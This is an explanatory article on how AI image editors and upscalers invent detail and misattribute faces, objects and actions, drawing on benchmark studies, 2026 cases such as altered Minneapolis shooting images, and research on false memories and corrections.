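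That is decent evidence for the explanation, but most of the improvement in $\beta$ came from one of its two scores. The match with the reversed sentence dropped from 79.7 to 65.8, while the match with the requested one barely rose, from 56.6 to 57.9. ReBind mainly steered the model away from the familiar scene and was much less successful at getting it to draw the requested one.

Familiar scenes of people are often stereotypes. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) used what they called the Paired Stereotype Test. They asked DALL-E 3 for pictures of two people, one with a job associated with men and the other with a job associated with women, such as a CEO and an assistant. The test included every pairing of 20 jobs of each kind, in both orders, and human annotators recorded whether each figure looked like a man or a woman.

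The share of figures who fitted the stereotype was 55% when DALL-E 3 drew one person at a time and 74% when it drew pairs. The stereotype score, which is the average of +1 for each figure who fits and −1 for each who doesn't, times 100, rose from 10.0 to 47.4. All of the rise came from the jobs associated with men. Only 35% of the figures in those jobs were men when drawn alone, perhaps because OpenAI had worked on making DALL-E 3's pictures more varied, but 75% were men when drawn next to someone in a job associated with women. A model can therefore look unbiased in tests with one person and still follow the stereotype when it has to assign two roles.

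The effect was smaller when the two people differed only in rank, like a manager and an assistant in the same trade. In those cases, the share fitting the stereotype rose from 52% to 59%. Wan and Chang tested only one model, which is now old, and they studied job titles rather than actions.

*Strike a POSE* (2026) compares what a man and a woman are doing in separate pictures generated from the same random noise. In its example, both pose for the camera when the prompt names no job, but when the prompt makes them chefs, only the man is cooking. Such gaps in activity appear only when the prompt names an occupation, and they are largest in occupations with few women. The comparison doesn't show what happens when a man and a woman share a picture and only one of them can be doing the work.

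Newer models haven't reliably fixed the underlying skew. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found men in 76.4% of 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations from four generations of Stable Diffusion. The popular Stable Diffusion XL was more skewed than the older version 1.5. A preliminary check suggested that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 is less biased.

All of this concerns invented people, whereas *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested edits of real faces. One experiment paired a photograph of a man with one of a woman and gave two open editors, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit, prompts naming 50 occupations. The results shifted towards the stereotyped gender 84% of the time with FLUX.2-dev and 86% with Qwen-Image-Edit. In the main experiment, which gave the editor a single portrait, the editors mostly preserved gender. The average change was between 1.2 and 1.4 on a scale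 from 1 (none) to 5 (maximum). The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is similar to the one Wan and Chang found between one person and two.

Suppose a photograph shows a female surgeon and a male nurse, both in scrubs, and the instruction is "make the surgeon point at the monitor". If their clothes don't show who the surgeon is, the editor may pick the man because it associates surgeons with men, and the edited photograph would then show the nurse pointing. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

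There is less evidence on race, because none of these studies gave two people of different races unequal roles. Seo and colleagues did find that the editors changed some people's appearance more than others'. They used 84 portraits, balanced by race, gender and age, and 20 prompts that never mentioned race or skin tone. Skin became lighter in 72% to 75% of edits of Indian and Black people and in 44% of edits of White people. These figures come from vision-language models. Human raters saw the same kind of disparity but much less lightening overall. Seo and colleagues don't attribute the disparity to the training data, because their experiment couldn't separate it from other causes. An edit that changes how someone looks makes it easier for viewers to mistake them for somebody else.

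### Faces, clothes and objects on the wrong person

Identity leakage occurs when the features of one person appear on another in the same picture. It has a lot to do with attention, the operation through which each patch of the emerging picture takes in information from the words of the prompt. Every patch $s$ has a list of numbers $Q(s)$ and every word $a$ has a list $K(a)$, both of length $d$. The closer the match between them, measured as

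$$\frac{Q(s)^{\top}K(a)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

the more that word influences that patch. Take the prompt "a man holding an umbrella next to a man holding a phone". The word "umbrella" should affect only the patches around the first man's hand. But the patches around the second man's hand look much the same to the network, so they may match "umbrella" almost as well, and he may end up holding one too.

Zhang, Zhao and Gao (2026), in *MultiCompose*, describe this kind of leakage for clothes, accessories and held objects, and counter it by subtracting a penalty from the match:

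$$\frac{Q(s)^{\top}K(a)}{\sqrt{d}} - \alpha\,\bigl(1 - O_i(s)\bigr).$$

Here $O_i(s)$ measures, from 0 to 1, how far patch $s$ belongs to person $i$, whom the word is meant to describe, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is close to zero on that person's own body and weakens the word's influence on anyone else's. The correction is for a text-to-image system built on Stable Diffusion XL. Ordinary attention has no such term, so the model has to learn from examples alone which words belong to which body.

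In an editor like FLUX.1 Kontext, the network can use patches of the original photograph when it generates patches of the new picture. If the photograph shows Ana and Ben, Ben's face is among the network's inputs when it redraws Ana's, and nothing in the design prevents the network from using it.

MultiBind, the benchmark described earlier in which models rebuild real group photographs, separates leakage from plain loss of likeness. Tian and colleagues compare each person $i$ in the rebuilt picture with each person $j$ in the original and compute

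$$\Delta_{ij} = \text{sim}(\text{rebuilt } i, \text{real } j) - \text{sim}(\text{real } i, \text{real } j).$$

If Ana's rebuilt face has a similarity of 0.5 to Ben's real face, and their real faces have a similarity of 0.2, the leakage is 0.3. Without the subtraction, a photograph of two sisters would count as a failure just because they look alike. When $i$ and $j$ are the same person, the formula gives how much of their own likeness that person has lost.

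Tian and colleagues use these numbers to distinguish several patterns. In drift, a person stops looking like themselves but doesn't look like anyone else in the picture. In blending, a rebuilt person matches two or more of the originals. In dominance, everyone matches the same original. In a swap, people exchange identities without blending.

The models failed in different ways. Seedream 4.5 blended faces in 53.7% of its pictures, and one face dominated in 14.5%, but only 12.1% of people lost their own likeness. It preserved the facial detail from the reference pictures but put it on the wrong people. HunyuanImage-3.0 had less blending, at 15.8%, mainly because 45.6% of people became unrecognisable, which left fewer likenesses to blend. Even the two best models, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, blended faces in about a quarter of their pictures.

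The best models swapped clothes and hair between people in 2% to 2.5% of pictures, while Qwen-Image-Edit did so in 22.9%. In a blurry picture of a scuffle, where viewers identify people by a red jacket or a grey hood, swapping the clothes has the same effect as swapping the faces.

*Cross-Person Identity Change Under Source-Coupled Multi-Human Generation* (Al-Edreesi, Al-Gaphari and colleagues, October 2026) looked at the person the user isn't trying to change. The researchers used UniPortrait, a system that places people from reference portraits into new scenes. They regenerated each of 119 synthetic two-person scenes three times. The network could draw on the original scene but was given the reference portrait of only one person, the target. A face-recognition model then scored how closely each face matched its own portrait, with 1 being a perfect match.

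The bystander's similarity fell by 0.568 on average, and it fell in all 304 pictures that could be measured. The target's similarity also fell, by 0.237. When Al-Edreesi and colleagues supplied portraits of both people instead of one, similarity was 0.513 higher for the bystander and 0.159 higher for the target. Of 400 human judgments about the bystander, 370 favoured the version made with both portraits and none favoured the version made with one.

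The obvious explanation is that the network needs a good source for every face it draws, including those it is supposed to leave unchanged, and the original scene wasn't good enough. The experiment can't quite prove this, because supplying the additional portrait also switched UniPortrait into a different mode with different internal settings. It also doesn't show whether the bystander came to look like the target or like nobody in particular. UniPortrait runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much older model than those in current products, and it regenerated the whole scene instead of making a local edit. A current editor normally takes every face from the photograph itself, which helps if the faces are large and sharp, but much less if the bystander's face is a dozen pixels wide.

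### Detail the camera did not record

Suppose a bystander films an arrest from across the street, and one frame shows a man with a dark smudge in his hand, a few pixels across. If someone asks an AI tool to sharpen the frame, the tool can follow the instruction perfectly and still show the man holding an object he never held. The AI-enhanced images from Minneapolis came from requests of this sort.

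The difficulty starts in the camera. A blurred or distant view averages light that a closer one would have recorded separately, and the photograph records only the average. If one grey pixel stands in for a block of four, with values from 0 (black) to 255 (white), about 11 million different blocks have an average of exactly 128. For a whole hand, an enormous number of sharp pictures would shrink to the same smudge. Most of them are random noise, but some show a phone, some a wallet and some a pistol.

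Older sharpening software averaged the possibilities. Its makers trained it to minimize the squared error per pixel, and the answer that does so is the average of all the sharp pictures that fit the blurry one. If an object could be a phone, a wallet or a pistol, the average is a dark smudge. *Hallucination Score (2025)*, a study of errors in AI upscaling, gives this explanation for the blurriness of older methods. The smudge looked disappointing, but it showed that the object was unclear.

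A generative model draws one of the possible pictures instead of averaging them. If $y$ is the blurred photograph and $x$ a sharp one, the probability of each candidate is

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(x).$$

The factor $p(y \mid x)$ is how well the candidate accounts for the smudge, and $p(x)$ is how common such a picture is in what the model has learned. With a sharp photograph, the first factor rules out nearly everything except the truth. When a smudge fits a phone, a wallet and a pistol equally well, that factor rules out none of them, and the choice among them depends entirely on $p(x)$. If men standing like this in the training pictures hold a phone 60% of the time, a wallet 30% and a pistol 10%, an ideal model would produce the three objects in those proportions, whatever this man was holding.

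The instruction shifts these odds. Typing "sharpen the gun in his hand" makes a pistol far more likely, although the photograph is no clearer. Some upscalers do something similar without the user's help. They label the contents of the blurred picture and then use the labels to guide the sharpening, and *Hallucination Score* points out that a wrong label can lead to wrong detail.

A face a dozen pixels wide could also match many different detailed faces, and the model draws one of them. That face may match no real person, or it may happen to resemble someone who was nowhere near the scene.

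The model draws unlikely objects as sharply as likely ones. If it had a one-in-ten chance of drawing a pistol and a six-in-ten chance of drawing a phone, either would have crisp edges and a natural shadow, and the finished picture wouldn't show that the other was possible. Repeating the edit with different random noise would sometimes reveal the alternatives, but getting the same object each time is weak evidence that it is correct. If the training pictures made a phone 95% likely, all five of five attempts would usually show a phone, even if the man was holding a wallet.

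Shrinking the sharpened picture and comparing it with the original can't show whether the smudge was a phone, a wallet or a pistol, because all three would shrink back to the same smudge. If the smudge doesn't reappear, the tool has added something inconsistent with the original.

The usual measures of image quality are not much help in detecting invented content. *Hallucination Score* had 11 people rate 276 upscaled pictures for invented or distorted content, and GPT-4o's ratings differed from the people's average by no more than individual people's ratings typically did. GPT-4o then rated about 3,000 pictures, and most of the correlations between its ratings and standard measures were weak. It tended to rate sharper pictures slightly worse. The errors included feathers on a stone, altered lettering and faces that had become different people. GPT-4o found them by comparing each picture with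 the true sharp photograph, which usually isn't available in a dispute over what a man was holding.

A tool could also leave the smudge alone. *TGSR* (2026) describes an upscaler that does this for writing. Trained on examples of wrongly invented text, it sharpens lettering only where it is likely to recover the right characters. It still sharpens everything else in the scene as usual, including whatever people are holding.

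## What happened when AI-enhanced images from Minneapolis misstated who did what?

In January 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed two people in Minneapolis, Renee Good on the 7th and Alex Pretti on the 24th. Bystanders filmed both shootings, and social media users soon shared altered frames from the videos. One frame appeared to show Pretti holding a gun, but he was holding a phone. Others appeared to show the face of the masked agent who shot Good, but the face was AI-generated, and people directed their anger at two men who had nothing to do with the shooting.

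The pictures showed real people in real events, unlike the synthetic figures in most benchmarks. Fact-checkers compared them with the original videos, so there is little doubt about what is wrong with them. It is less clear who made the pictures and what instructions they gave the AI.

### A phone, a holster and a gun

Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse, did have a gun with him on the day he died. The Department of Homeland Security said that Border Patrol officers shot him in self-defence after he approached them with a 9 mm handgun. The videos contradict this. Briceño (2026) reported for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, that they show him from several angles with a phone in his hand before agents tackled him. Authenticated footage then shows an agent taking the gun from a holster on Pretti's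 belt before the shooting began.

The altered frame shows a moment between the removal of the gun and the shots. In *Fact Check*, an article for the site Lead Stories, Thompson traced the frame to 1 minute and 3 seconds into a video apparently filmed by a woman in a pink coat. People had already brightened and sharpened many copies of the video, so Thompson looked for one that seemed untouched. In that copy, the area showing Pretti is dark and very blurry.

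The altered version is crisp, but much of the new detail is absurd. The agent kneeling next to Pretti has no head or hands. Another agent's hand, sharp enough to show a wedding ring, is where his head should be. One boot has become a chunk of ice, and a pile of metal objects lies under one of the agents. Oren Etzioni, who founded the detection group TrueMedia, pointed out to Briceño that the kneeling agent's rifle is partly sunk into the ground. The road is bare, grainy asphalt, but in the videos it has a layer of dirt and snow.

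The AI-enhanced image shows what looks like a handgun in Pretti's right hand. He was actually holding a phone, and an agent in a grey coat had already taken the only gun he is known to have had. Because he had been carrying a gun, it was easier to believe the picture, which falsely suggested that he was holding it just before the agents shot him.

The enhanced image adds a gun to Pretti's hand and leaves the roles unchanged, since the agents are still restraining him. But the gun makes the shooting look like a response to a threat, and whether it was one was the point in dispute.

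### Where the frame came from

On January 26 Briceño uploaded the picture to Gemini, Google's AI system, which found a SynthID watermark, an invisible mark that Google adds to images its tools make or edit. The watermark is good evidence that someone used Google's software on the picture, but it can't show what instructions they typed.

Briceño writes only that the picture may have come from a request to "enhance" a screenshot. Thompson and the forensic experts cited in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) treat enhancement as a fact. Briceño's caution seems right, because nobody appears to have published the instruction or identified the person who made the picture.

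An "enhance" request is still the most likely origin. People were making such requests at the time. The newsletter Indicator cites BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, on attempts to enhance images of Pretti's encounter with the agents. The errors also look accidental. An AI editor redrawing a blurry frame is likely to make mistakes all over it, whereas someone who wanted to put a gun in Pretti's hand had no reason to remove an agent's head and would probably have tried again after seeing the result.

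That doesn't rule out an instruction that mentioned a gun, which could have produced much the same picture, including the missing head. In that case, the gun would have come from the user's false belief rather than a random software error.

### One picture for opposite claims

The best-known person to share the frame early on was Raymond "Tony" Thomas, a retired US general. He posted it on X on January 25 together with a post by Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, who had called Pretti a "would-be assassin". Thomas added no comment, so it is unclear from the post alone whether he meant to show that Pretti was armed or to answer Miller with a picture of a man pinned to the ground.

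Some commenters cited the picture as proof that Pretti had a gun in his hand before the agents shot him. Users shared the picture on Facebook, Instagram and Threads as well as X. Fact-checkers recorded the claim circulating but didn't measure how many people believed it.

The frame also appealed to people angry at the agents, because it shows one of them pointing a gun at Pretti's head. The Minnesota Star Tribune took its copy from the X account of Fred Guttenberg, a gun-control campaigner. According to the newspaper's article, someone who tells a friend that the picture is fake may seem to be siding with the agents, when they only mean that software has altered it. Hany Farid, the image-forensics specialist, told the newspaper that this picture is more complicated than many AI images because it mixes a real scene with invented details.

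### The frame in the Senate

Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, displayed the frame during a speech condemning the killing, which the Congressional Record (2026) dates to Wednesday, January 28. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that he posted a video of the speech on X on Thursday, the next day. His message began "I am on the Senate floor", which makes it sound as if he gave the speech that day.

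| January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 24 | Agents kill Pretti, and the news site Drop Site News posts the bystander's video |
| Sunday 25 | Thomas posts the altered frame |
| Monday 26 | Briceño finds Google's watermark |
| Tuesday 27 | PolitiFact publishes Briceño's fact-check |
| Wednesday 28 | Durbin shows the frame in the Senate |
| Thursday 29 | Durbin posts the video of his speech |
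| Friday 30 | Durbin's office acknowledges the mistake |

A public fact-check was therefore available the day before the speech. Durbin's staff told AFP that they had used a widely circulated picture and hadn't realised until afterwards that it was altered.

Durbin used the picture to argue that Pretti was not a threat. "In his right hand is his camera," he told the Senate, adding that there was "no gun obvious". He then said that the photo told the story. He was correct that Pretti wasn't holding a gun, and the original videos supported him. Calling a phone a camera is a small slip. But the altered frame was not evidence for his claim, because other people had taken the same object for a weapon and nothing in the picture could show who was right.

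Durbin's spokesperson called the image "slightly edited" and said that the staff regretted the mistake. "Slightly" understates the editing in a picture that includes a headless man. It also doesn't reflect the problem with the object in Pretti's hand, which takes up very little of the frame but was the detail Durbin had asked senators to look at.

The correction did not reach every published version of the speech. In May 2026, the video's page on Senator Dick Durbin's website, *Sen. Durbin on Alex Pretti Shooting and DHS Funding*, still had no note about the image. The Senate Judiciary Committee's press release, *Durbin Responds To The Killing Of Alex Pretti On The Senate Floor*, quotes other parts of the speech but leaves out his description of the picture. That may have been deliberate or just ordinary trimming. The description remains in the Congressional Record, where readers cannot tell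 that the "photo" was partly generated by an AI model.

### The "unmasked" agent and the two Steve Groves

Seventeen days before Pretti's death, an immigration agent shot Good, who was also 37, at close range as she started to drive away from agents who had approached her vehicle. The agent wears a mask throughout the bystander's video. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that X users then uploaded images of the agent and asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to remove the mask. Grok removed it and filled in the hidden part of his face.

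Reconstructing a masked face is harder than sharpening a blurred one because a mask hides the mouth and jaw completely, while a blur leaves some trace of the face in the picture. Farid told NPR that an AI-enhanced face may look clear and still be worthless for identifying anyone.

Several AI-enhanced images of the agent without his mask circulated. In one he holds a phone in one hand and points with the other, and in another he is smiling. The mask covered his mouth in the video, so the model must have added the smile. That image misrepresents how he behaved at the scene of a killing, as well as what his face looks like.

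It is well established that Grok produced unmasked images of the agent for users who asked, but less certain that the viral picture was one of them. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* says only that the image appeared to come from Grok, and Tuquero couldn't determine which accounts had shared the viral images first.

By the evening of the shooting, people were sharing the invented face under the name Steve Grove. It is unclear where the name came from. Someone may have thought the face looked like a Steve Grove they knew of, or the name may have begun as a separate rumour that people later attached to the face.

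By the next morning, people were attacking the Facebook page of Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop called Sigwo Arms in Springfield, Missouri. Grove told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota, didn't work for ICE and had retired from the Army National Guard in 2023. He told a local newspaper that he was either in his shop or at home on the day of the shooting. Tuquero writes that Grove resembles the man in the AI images, but Grove pointed out that he never goes by "Steve" and has 20 inches of hair.

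Meta, which owns Facebook, removed Grove's personal account and quickly rejected his appeal, as he described on his shop's page. He blamed the online speculation for the removal. The timing makes that plausible, but Tuquero's article gives no explanation from Meta. Complaints from strangers could have triggered the removal, but so could something unrelated.

The other Steve Grove was the publisher and chief executive of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The newspaper said the agent had no known connection with it, and that it was monitoring what it believed to be a coordinated disinformation campaign. If people picked out the publisher, they probably did so because of his name and workplace, since no report mentions that he looked like the picture. It is therefore hard to say how much of the harm to either man came from the AI image. A false name can cause trouble without a picture, but this one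 came with what looked like photographic proof, and the Steve Grove in Springfield happened to look somewhat like the man in the image.

The Minnesota Star Tribune, NPR and other outlets identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. The Star Tribune had an obvious interest in clearing its publisher, but other evidence also pointed to Ross. Court documents showed that a car had dragged him during a traffic stop in June 2025, and Vice President JD Vance and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said the same thing had happened to the agent who shot Good. The Department of Homeland Security refused to name the agent. According to the Star Tribune, Ross's face did not match the AI-generated one.

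The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, now lists the case as *Incident 1334*. The entry describes the link between the image and the harassment as alleged. It cites only the NPR story, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Some of the altered pictures from Minneapolis were made from photographs that were already clear and needed no enhancement. On January 22, Noem's X account posted a photograph of the activist and lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong after her arrest for disrupting a church service. Minutes later, the White House posted a version in which she seemed to be crying. The Minnesota Star Tribune reports that video of the arrest showed no tears.

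### Biddeford and Fairford

People kept sharpening news pictures after January. On July 13, 2026, a Threads user posted a crisp image of two ICE officers at the scene of a shooting in Biddeford, Maine. The caption called them murderers and urged readers to "make them famous". In another *Fact Check*, Thompson matched the image to a blurry video from the same day, in which one officer has his arm over the other's shoulder.

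The sharpened image got several details wrong. The model changed a chest patch from "POLICE ICE" to "POLICE" and added an American flag to the hat, with 19 stripes instead of 13. It also replaced a tattoo on one officer's left forearm with bare skin and sunlit hair. The missing tattoo is the most important error, because the tattoo could help confirm or rule out that someone was the officer in the video, and anyone using the sharpened image to find him would look for a man without one.

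Thompson also ran the image through a detector from the company Hive, which rated it AI-generated with 99.8% confidence. The comparison with the video is stronger evidence. Farid doesn't recommend detection apps because he considers them unreliable, and any reader can check for the missing tattoo.

In September, an X user posted a sharp version of a blurry news photograph that showed police arresting several men near RAF Fairford, an air base in England, and claimed that police had released the image. The user also joked about asking the politician Jacob Rees-Mogg to verify that the suspects were British, and ended the post by calling it satire. According to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), OpenAI's detection tool found that the company's software had created or edited the picture. The blurry photograph was probably the source, but this time the fact-check didn't list any details that the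 software had changed.

The satirical label helps only while the picture stays with the post. Someone who saves the picture alone has what looks like a clear photograph of criminal suspects.

Both cases resemble the unmasking of the agent who shot Good, because in each, AI turned a poor image of people accused of something serious into a clear one. The cases are good evidence that this practice continued, but neither fact-check mentions viewers mistaking an innocent person for one of the men, so they aren't good evidence that it led to the same harm.

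### The swap that nobody has documented

There is no known documented case of an AI editor accidentally swapping the actions of two identifiable people in a picture that then circulated as real. The closest is the Good case, where the agent's real act was shown with the wrong face, but that face didn't belong to anyone else in the scene. A thorough search of fact-checks, court papers and complaints to software companies might still find an accidental swap.

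An AI edit could swap who did what without leaving a public trace. The person who requested the edit often knows what really happened and can discard a bad result. If they post it anyway, outsiders may have no reason to doubt it unless they have seen the original. If someone in the picture complains, it may be impossible to tell whether the software made a mistake or the user asked for a false image. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that such swaps are rare.

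### Does the observation hold?

People who sharpen pictures with AI sometimes argue that it does no harm if the picture's main point is still true. Olivia Reingold, a journalist who writes for The Free Press, made this argument in November 2026 after attending the election-night party of Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate race. She had posted a picture of a woman's feet and handbag on X, with a list of the designer goods she had spotted at the party, including Valentino heels and a Chanel bag. Many readers thought she meant that El-Sayed's supporters were rich and out of touch.

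Landymore (2026), in *Journalist Admits She Used AI to Edit Photo Smearing Democrat Voters*, reports that observers noticed the picture's glossy look and that detection tools found watermark data from an OpenAI model. *Vanity Fair* then found that the Chanel bag didn't match any style the company had sold, and that the shoe straps had several punched holes that real Valentino straps lack.

Reingold replied that she had used ChatGPT to "brighten and sharpen" the photograph. The A.V. Club's *Journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with AI* quotes the rest of her statement, in which she wrote that the picture still showed a real woman who was really wearing Valentino shoes with a Chanel bag, and that "the observation holds."

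She may well be right about the shoes and the bag. She was there, and the odd straps don't prove that the real shoes weren't Valentino, because ChatGPT could easily have distorted a genuine pair. The A.V. Club goes too far when it says that the picture was not of a real Michigander. Running a photograph through ChatGPT makes its details unreliable, but it doesn't mean the woman in it was invented.

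However, Reingold was defending the observation, while her critics were mostly objecting to the picture. A reader who didn't trust her could have checked an ordinary photograph for the details that distinguish a real Chanel bag from a copy, but in the edited picture those details were partly ChatGPT's work. It doesn't help much that the picture "still shows" a Chanel bag, since a model trained on many pictures of such bags could draw one from an unclear original. Reingold might be right, but readers could no longer use the picture to confirm it.

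Photographers have always brightened dark pictures, as Reingold could fairly say. But ordinary brightening changes the tones that the camera recorded, whereas ChatGPT can add straps and holes that weren't in the original photo. The stakes were also low in her case, because the picture didn't show the woman's face and at worst suggested that she had expensive taste.

The same defence would work for Durbin, who was also right that Pretti had no gun in his hand. But the videos establish that, and someone who used the same frame to argue the opposite could have defended it in the same words. An observation like this has to be checked against other evidence, and Reingold's unedited photograph, however dark, would be a better place to start than the version she posted.

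## Do viewers believe the altered picture, and does a correction undo it?

Altered pictures change what some viewers believe and remember, but the effects vary, and explaining the alteration only sometimes removes them. The evidence comes from experiments using pictures that researchers altered on purpose or fakes already circulating online. None used a picture in which an AI editor had accidentally attributed one person's action to another.

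### Roles at a glance

Viewers can see at a glance who is shoving whom in a photograph. In 2013 Hafri, Papafragou and Trueswell showed English-speaking adults scenes, such as a girl pushing a boy, for either 37 or 73 milliseconds, then asked questions such as whether the boy was performing the action. According to *Thematic roles*, a review of research on how people think about who acts and who is acted on, the answers were better than guesses even at 37 milliseconds, much shorter than a blink.

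People also seem to notice roles when nobody asks about them. Hafri, Trueswell and Strickland later asked participants only which side of the picture a particular person was on. Participants answered more slowly when that person had switched between performing the action and receiving it since the previous picture.

People can do better than guessing and still be unreliable, and other experiments give longer times. In *Actions at a glance* (2025), Reger, Vrabie and colleagues asked people to describe briefly shown pictures in their own words. People needed about 60 milliseconds to recognise the action, 68 for objects and 84 for the setting. Dobel and colleagues found in 2007 that people identified the action in line drawings of complex scenes only 19% of the time after 100 milliseconds and 46% after 300.

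Viewers can recognize who is doing what to whom in a fraction of a second. If an editor reverses Ana's push so that Ben seems to be pushing her, most viewers will probably take in the false roles before they look at the caption or notice a badly drawn finger. Even someone who had seen the original might not notice the change, because people tend to remember actions better than who performed them.

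### Accusing a partner

The experiment closest to a false accusation used doctored video. In Wade, Green and Nash (2010), *Can Fabricated Evidence Induce False Eyewitness Testimony?*, 60 people played a gambling game in pairs, with a shared bank of fake money. The researchers secretly filmed the games and altered the footage so that one player appeared to cheat. They later told the player's partner that the player had cheated and asked for a signed statement confirming it. Partners were supposed to sign only if they had seen the cheating themselves, and the researchers said that the statement could lead to disciplinary action.

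A third of the participants saw the doctored video, a third were told that a video existed, and the rest heard only the accusation. Nearly 40% of those who saw the video signed when first asked, and another 10% signed when asked again. About 10% of those who were only told about the video signed, as did about 5% of those who heard only the accusation. Each group had just 20 people, so 5% is one person and the exact ratios mean little, but the difference between ten signatures and one or two is unlikely to be due to chance.

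Some of the people who signed may have come to remember the cheating, while others may have decided that the video proved it and signed without remembering anything. The difference would matter little to the person accused. These witnesses had sat next to the accused during the game, whereas most people who see an altered news picture have no memory of the event to compare it with.

### Memory after an AI edit

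Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested AI edits directly in *Synthetic Human Memories*. They showed 200 people in the United States 24 pictures over two minutes, had them play Pac-Man for two more, and then showed them a second set labelled as AI-enhanced. One group saw the same pictures again. Another saw a set in which Photoshop's AI tools had altered half of the pictures, for example by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. A third group saw five-second AI-generated videos made from the original pictures, and a fourth saw videos made from the edited ones.

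Everyone then answered one question about each original, such as whether the bride had been smiling, while looking at a copy with the relevant part hidden. The table covers the 12 pictures that the AI edited for some of the groups. The remaining answers were "unsure".

| Second set | Wrong answers ("false memories") | Correct answers | Confidence in wrong answers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 18.9% | 66.2% | 4.5 |
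| Videos of the originals | 23.7% | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| Edited pictures | 31.4% | 53.9% | 5.0 |
| Videos of the edited pictures | 38.7% | 43.8% | 5.4 |

People who saw only the originals still got almost a fifth of the answers wrong, so ordinary forgetting accounts for most of the 31.4% error rate. The edited stills added about one and a half mistakes per person across the 12 pictures. Some of those were probably mix-ups between the original and edited versions. Someone who remembered a military vehicle but not which version it was in would count as having a false memory of the original.

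Edits to people had the largest effect. With stills, they raised the rate of wrong answers from 19.0% to 41.8%, while edits to objects raised it from 15.6% to 20.9%. This is weak evidence that adding an object, as in the frame of Alex Pretti, harms memory less than changing a person. The breakdown was exploratory, with only a handful of pictures of each kind, and a gun in someone's hand is probably more memorable than a stop sign.

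News outlets covered this experiment again in October 2026, and some made it sound new. gen-ai.news' *AI-Edited Photos Can Lead People to Form False Memories* (2026) called it a "newly highlighted study" without naming the paper. Yildirim's *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (2026) traces the story to a Washington Post interview with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. The Chinese outlet IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), also based on the Post's report, mentions 24 photographs and 200 participants. Maes co-wrote the paper that Pataranutaporn and colleagues formally published in April 2025, and the design matches, so the October reports describe the same experiment and don't add a second result that confirms it.

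Coverage of the study also slightly overstated its findings on confidence. Yildirim writes that people who saw the altered images were overconfident in their false recollections. Confidence was higher after edited stills than in the control group, but the paper reports a statistically significant difference only for videos of edited pictures. gen-ai.news suggests that this confidence could make people resistant to correction, which the experiment didn't test.

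### Does it have to be a picture?

Text can also plant false memories. TweakTown's *Scientists prove they can implant false memories into people with AI-generated deepfakes* describes an experiment with fake clips of films that were never made, including one with Charlize Theron as Captain Marvel. The clips fooled 49% of participants, but written descriptions of the false content were equally effective. Yildirim cites 2025 research in which both deepfakes and AI-written text planted memories of invented political scandals. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that misleading AI summaries of a video cut eyewitnesses' accuracy from 84% to 45%.

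An older experiment also suggests that people overestimate the influence of pictures. In 2002, researchers showed 20 people doctored photographs of themselves on a childhood balloon ride that never happened, and half of them recalled something of the ride after guided imagery exercises. Fstoppers' *How a Doctored Photo Created False Memories* (2026) attributes less than a third of the false memories to the photograph itself.

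This seems to conflict with the gambling experiment, where seeing the video had much more effect than hearing about it. But the people who only heard about the video didn't get a detailed description, and they had to put their names to an accusation. A picture may matter most when someone wants proof. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (Guo, Zhong and Hu, 2025) found that false headlines were more convincing with realistic images that strongly supported them. A sharp picture of Ben pushing Ana would be that kind of image for the headline "Ben attacks Ana".

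### The razor that changed hands

In the 1940s the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied how rumours change as people pass them on. One of their pictures showed a white man holding an open razor, apparently arguing with a Black man in a subway carriage. Someone described the picture to a person who couldn't see it, who repeated the description to another person, and so on through six or seven people. In more than half of the chains, at least one person said the Black man was holding the razor.

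This is a count of chains, and the share of people who made the mistake could have been much lower. If each of six people had an 11% chance of moving the razor, independently of the others, just over half of the chains would contain the mistake somewhere:

$$1 - 0.89^6 \approx 0.50.$$

Later accounts often misdescribed Allport and Postman's experiment as a study of eyewitnesses, in which more than half of the people who saw the picture misremembered who held the razor. Treadway and McCloskey (1987) documented the error in *Cite Unseen*. The person who started each chain could look at the picture while describing it, and nobody else in the chain had seen it. The experiment therefore measured how a spoken description changes as it passes from person to person. Allport and Postman said they couldn't tell whether the change came from hatred and fear of Black people or just from familiarity with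 a stereotype.

The experiment is still relevant to image editing because the last person in one of these chains could type the story into an editor and get what looks like a photograph of the wrong man holding the razor.

### Explaining how the picture was altered

Ruffin, Wang and Levchenko (2023), in *Explaining Why Fake Photos are Fake*, first tested whether people could spot altered photographs without help. They showed 113 people six photographs each, half of them fakes that had circulated online. Participants averaged 60% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 71% of the fakes but also 44% of the genuine photographs. When they correctly flagged a fake, they found the altered area only 38% of the time.

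A second survey, with 543 people, tested the effect of explaining the fakes. One group saw original photographs, another saw the faked versions, and a third saw the fakes with a short note and an inset showing the original part. Everyone rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with the claim each fake seemed designed to support. For the fake of Joe Biden, the claim was that he touches women inappropriately. They also rated their feelings towards the person shown.

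The table gives the differences in scale points after allowing for gender and prior opinions. An asterisk marks the statistically significant ones.

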